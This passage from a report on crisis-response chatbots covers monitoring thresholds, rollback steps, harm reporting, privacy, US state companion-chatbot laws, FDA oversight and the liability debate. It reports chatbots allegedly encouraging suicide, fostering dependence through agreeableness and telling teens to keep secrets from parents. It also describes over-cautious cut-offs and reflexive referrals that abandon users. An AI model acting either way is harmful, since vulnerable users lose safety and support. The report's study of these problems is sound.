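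Committee members also warned about products that drift from their intended use. A chatbot sold to help people sleep may become the only confidant of someone who is suicidal at 3 a.m. Developers can detect this drift by tracking the share of conversations that involve a crisis. They should treat a steady rise as a reason to add human support, even if the chatbot's replies are good.

Retesting is harder when the product changes constantly. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research nonprofit, told the meeting that evaluating such systems is nearly impossible. The FDA already lets makers of other AI devices describe planned updates, and how they will check them, in a predetermined change control plan. A chatbot developer can write a similar plan, and can also make fewer changes. A developer that uses another company's model should stay on a fixed version where it can, and switch to a new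 version only after that version has passed testing.

Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked the FDA to require an interface that would let independent researchers, clinicians and patients test these products with simulated crises. Tessa had no such interface, and an outsider found its worst fault when she tried the chatbot on her own initiative.

### Work out a threshold before release

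Suppose a developer has undertaken to keep false negatives below 1% of crisis conversations, and clinicians review 300 randomly chosen crisis conversations a week. At a rate of exactly 1%, they would find three failures in an average week, but some weeks would have more by chance. The developer needs a threshold that a chatbot at the 1% limit will rarely reach, but that a much worse one will reach soon:

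| Failures that trigger action | Chance of an alarm in a week if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 8.3% | 89% |
| 8 or more | 1.1% | 68% |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 41% |

A threshold of six would raise a false alarm about every 12 weeks, and the staff might learn to ignore the alarms. With a threshold of ten, a tripled failure rate would probably go unnoticed in the first week. Eight is a reasonable compromise. It would raise a false alarm about once every 87 weeks and have about a 90% chance of catching a tripled failure rate within two weeks.

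If clinicians find eight failures, the developer takes these steps the same day:

1. Stop admitting new users.
2. Go back to the last version that passed its tests.
3. Have clinicians read that week's other crisis conversations, and contact people who didn't get the required help, if they agreed to be contacted.
4. Restore the newer version only after someone has found the cause and the corrected version has passed the full set of tests.

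If the older version also reaches eight failures the following week, the developer switches the chatbot to stop-and-refer, with a one-touch connection to a crisis line.

A service with only 20 crisis conversations a week would need 15 weeks to collect 300. Its clinicians should read every crisis conversation, and the service has to rely more on retesting and on a rule for responding to single events.

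Some failures are too serious to count up over a week. A small service should take a version down the same day if even one of its replies encourages suicide. In a service with a million crisis conversations a week, a failure rate of one in a million would trigger that rule about once a week, and the frequent shutdowns would take help away from other users. A service of that size should instead switch off the feature involved, such as role-play, and immediately search for similar conversations.

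A user's death should always lead to a review, but it can't be an automatic reason to withdraw the chatbot. In Simon's trial, about 0.24% of participants died by suicide over 18 months. At that rate, about 24 of every 10,000 users at similar risk would die in the same period even if the chatbot had no effect. Reviewers should look for replies that a trained responder would not have given, and compare the overall rate of self-harm with the rate among similar people who were not offered the chatbot.

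Someone who can act on these thresholds without asking a manager has to be on duty, even at night. The developer should also prepare the message users will see if the chatbot closes, and let users keep any safety plan they have written. NEDA withdrew the chatbot Tessa quickly, but it had already closed the helpline that people might have gone back to.

### Let people report harm, and tell them who reads what

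Clinicians who review conversations see only what a user typed. But a mother may know that her son stopped seeing his friends, and a therapist may hear that the chatbot advised a patient to keep a secret. The developer needs a reporting form that works without an account, because these people are not users and the user may have died. An employee who can suspend the chatbot should read each report within a day, record which version was involved, and tell the person who sent the report what happened next.

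Reports should go into one register so that patterns are visible. When Wells asked Cass for details of the early 2023 incident, the company said its privacy policy required the approval of the user involved. The policy was meant to protect that user, but it also kept the public from learning about a failure. A developer can avoid this by telling users at the start that it may publish descriptions of errors with all identifying details removed.

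Before users disclose anything, they need to know whether a person may read the conversation, how long the company keeps it, whether it is used to train models, and who might receive an alert. Mental health apps have a poor record on privacy and security. Context reports that the Mozilla Foundation examined 32 mental health and prayer apps and had strong concerns about how 28 of them managed user data. Twenty-five failed to meet basic security standards, such as requiring strong passwords. Woebot, one of the companies criticised, clarified its privacy policy after talking to Mozilla, which then withdrew its concerns.

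Four short sentences above the first message would inform users better than a general privacy policy that few people read. The developer should also not train on a user's conversations unless the user opts in, since someone deciding whether to mention suicide shouldn't have to find a setting first.

Keeping conversations private makes a chatbot's safety harder to monitor. Talk It Over let people choose whether anyone could ever read their conversation, and a crisis chatbot could offer the same choice after its first stage. But the people who choose privacy may include those with the most to hide, and the failure rate would not count their conversations. The developer should report how many people chose privacy, and should not assume that the chatbot served them as well as everyone else.

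### State laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may cover a general-purpose chatbot with memory. However, a California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with products sold as companions.

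The operator of a companion chatbot must:

- maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and publish its details online;
- tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
- from 1 July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and on how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year.

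Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater, and for legal fees.

The annual count of referrals will be a poor measure of safety. An operator that reports 50,000 referrals may have had 50,000 crisis conversations or 500,000. An earlier version of the bill, described in another California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and to submit to regular independent audits. The legislature dropped both requirements. With the number of detections, the state could at least have calculated how often a detected crisis led to a referral, although not how many crises the operator missed.

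The same draft would have made operators report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. That count would have made a chatbot look worse for asking directly about suicide, which is how a trained responder begins. The enacted law partly keeps this idea by requiring operators to report their protocols for prohibiting a chatbot "response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A cautious lawyer could read this as a reason to avoid the subject. However, the law doesn't require a chatbot to end the conversation after a referral, so a developer can comply and still let the chatbot keep talking with the user.

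New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to operate an AI companion without a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm. When the system detects either, it must refer the user to a service such as 988. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The "reasonable efforts" standard doesn't specify how many crises a system may miss, but a developer could show a court its measured failure rate and its record of acting on its thresholds as evidence of its efforts.

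States are adding rules, especially for children. The California bills signed in September 2026 include limits on children's chatbot sessions, and a New York bill against companion features considered unsafe for minors has reached a third reading in the state Senate (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*). In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A developer of a purpose-built system has to check each state's law before widening a release, and may have to leave some states out.

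None of these companion chatbot laws requires a staged release or a threshold for withdrawing the product. A company could comply with SB 243 by publishing a protocol and sending referrals, without ever finding out whether anyone used the referrals.

### The FDA, and rules in the UK and Europe

The FDA can require evidence that a product works before it goes on sale, but only if the product is a medical device. Whether it is a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Slides from the FDA (2025) give three examples. An app with daily tips for a positive outlook is not a device. An app that gives people with diagnosed anxiety a coping skill each day may be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for it. An app that delivers behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder alongside a clinician's treatment is subject to full oversight.

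Most mental health apps are marketed as wellness products that the FDA has neither reviewed nor authorised. The research institute Data & Society argued in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) that many developers deliberately choose labels such as "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid the rules.

At the November 2025 meeting, a psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, said that generative wellness products can stay low-risk under existing guidance. Zuckerman, however, said that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The audit of Ash supports her, since the product's wellness label didn't keep suicidal people away.

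The committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression who refuse therapy. Members saw a benefit in earlier and wider access to treatment, and were more comfortable with using the chatbot for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They hesitated to recommend it for people at risk of suicide without a clinician's oversight, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. They also wanted any analysis to consider false negatives and adverse events, and suggested a button for reaching further help with a single tap.

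The committee only advises, and the FDA has not yet turned its advice into rules. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments (RAPS's *GenAI*). MedTech Dive reported in September that no regulated device on the market used generative AI.

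The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in principle (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). A crisis chatbot that talks to someone alone at night would rank high on both measures. The paper also describes competency tests before release, with clinical confirmation, and closer monitoring for riskier products (AuntMinnie, *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*).

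Another idea is to let a company that makes a general model file technical information with the FDA for other firms to rely on. A firm that built a medical product on the model would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). That firm therefore couldn't answer a case like Tessa's by blaming its supplier.

In the UK and the European Union, too, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, and bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Neither provision specifies what a chatbot should do when someone mentions suicide. The UK's Online Safety Act covers content that encourages suicide, but Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users share content. In February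 2026, Samaritans was still asking the government to bring all chatbots under the Act.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Few specific rules are in force, so US states have turned to general laws against misleading consumers. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to die by suicide and caused other harms. It also alleges that ChatGPT's default settings let the company train it on users' conversations, however sensitive. The state wants damages and an end to the practices, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

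On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The alleged harms include promoting suicide, assisting with it or failing to discourage it. The states also claim that the company used ChatGPT's agreeableness and imitation of human emotion to make people dependent on it. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had shared with it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

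OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack. In the statement, quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide, in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate it. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections don't work as intended.

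No court has ruled on these claims. Unlike the families, a state can argue that OpenAI misled the public about safety without having to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. For other developers, the practical risk is in their advertising. A company that calls its chatbot safe for people in crisis should be able to produce the tests behind that claim, along with the failures it found.

### Does liability make chatbots safer?

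In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, argue that the threat of lawsuits makes chatbots worse at helping. No company can prevent every suicide, they say, so one that fears blame for any conversation later linked to a death will protect itself by pushing 988 at the first sign of distress or cutting the conversation off, and will invest less in detecting suicidal thoughts. They point to social media companies, which responded to regulatory pressure by restricting or banning discussion of suicide, and so drove some people to places with less support. They suggest that lawmakers consider liability shields like Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

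Some of the families' lawsuits support this worry. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, families in several suits filed in November 2025 demand that ChatGPT end conversations when users discuss self-harm and alert an emergency contact immediately after any suicidal ideation. Applying both measures to everyone with a passing thought of suicide would combine abandonment with over-escalation. NEDA's experience also fits, since legal risk was one of its stated reasons for closing a helpline whose staff would talk to a suicidal 11-year-old.

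Yet lawsuits seem to have led to improvements. In September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued, California's attorney general said he was encouraged by the steps OpenAI had taken since (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. OpenAI might have taken those steps without the lawsuit, but Meta's measures were part of its settlement. As long as most mental health chatbots reach the public without a regulator's review, a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can force a company to explain what it knew.

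Legal immunity as broad as Section 230's would remove that pressure from careful and careless developers. Lawmakers could instead protect only developers that meet a standard, such as independent testing, published failure rates, and proof that they acted when a threshold was crossed. Those developers could let their chatbots keep talking to a suicidal person without the conversation itself counting as evidence of negligence. A developer that received two warnings and corrected only the wording would lose the protection.

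Choosing the standard is difficult because no test score has yet been shown to predict whether people are safer, and a company could meet a fixed list of requirements while its product got worse. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen raised a related concern at the FDA meeting, that companies would hide behind an official authorisation when someone was harmed. A conditional shield would therefore need to be suspended whenever the chatbot changed substantially, until the new version had passed the same tests. It should also leave courts free to ask whether the developer ignored a danger that its own monitoring had revealed.
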